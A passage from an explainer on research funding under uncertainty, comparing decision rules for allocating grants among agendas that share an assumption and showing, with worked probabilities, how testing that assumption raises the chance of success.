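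If the funder instead divided the money equally between assumptions, half would go to the assumption the A agendas share and half to B's, enough for one full grant each. The funder would reach the same allocation as the optimizer without estimating any probabilities, but would still have to judge which agendas share an assumption.

The third rule keeps only choices that remain good under every plausible guess, as belief dominance does with conflicting experts. Here it supports one grant to an A agenda but leaves the second undecided, because A2 is better at one extreme and B at the other. The support for an A agenda adds little, since any two of the three agendas include at least one A. Never making the second grant would be a mistake, because A1 alone has only a 20% chance of success under the best guess.

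The rule is more useful if the funder can test the shared assumption while waiting. Suppose the assumption has a 50% chance of being right, and each A agenda has a 40% chance of success if it is. The funder pays for A1 now, then for A2 if the test supports the assumption and B if it does not. The chance of at least one success rises from 33.6% to 40.5% with a perfect test, and to 37.4% with a test that is right 80% of the time. Even the imperfect test adds more than twice as much as choosing B over A2 on today's guesses does, as long as the delay does not reduce the second agenda's chance of finishing in time.
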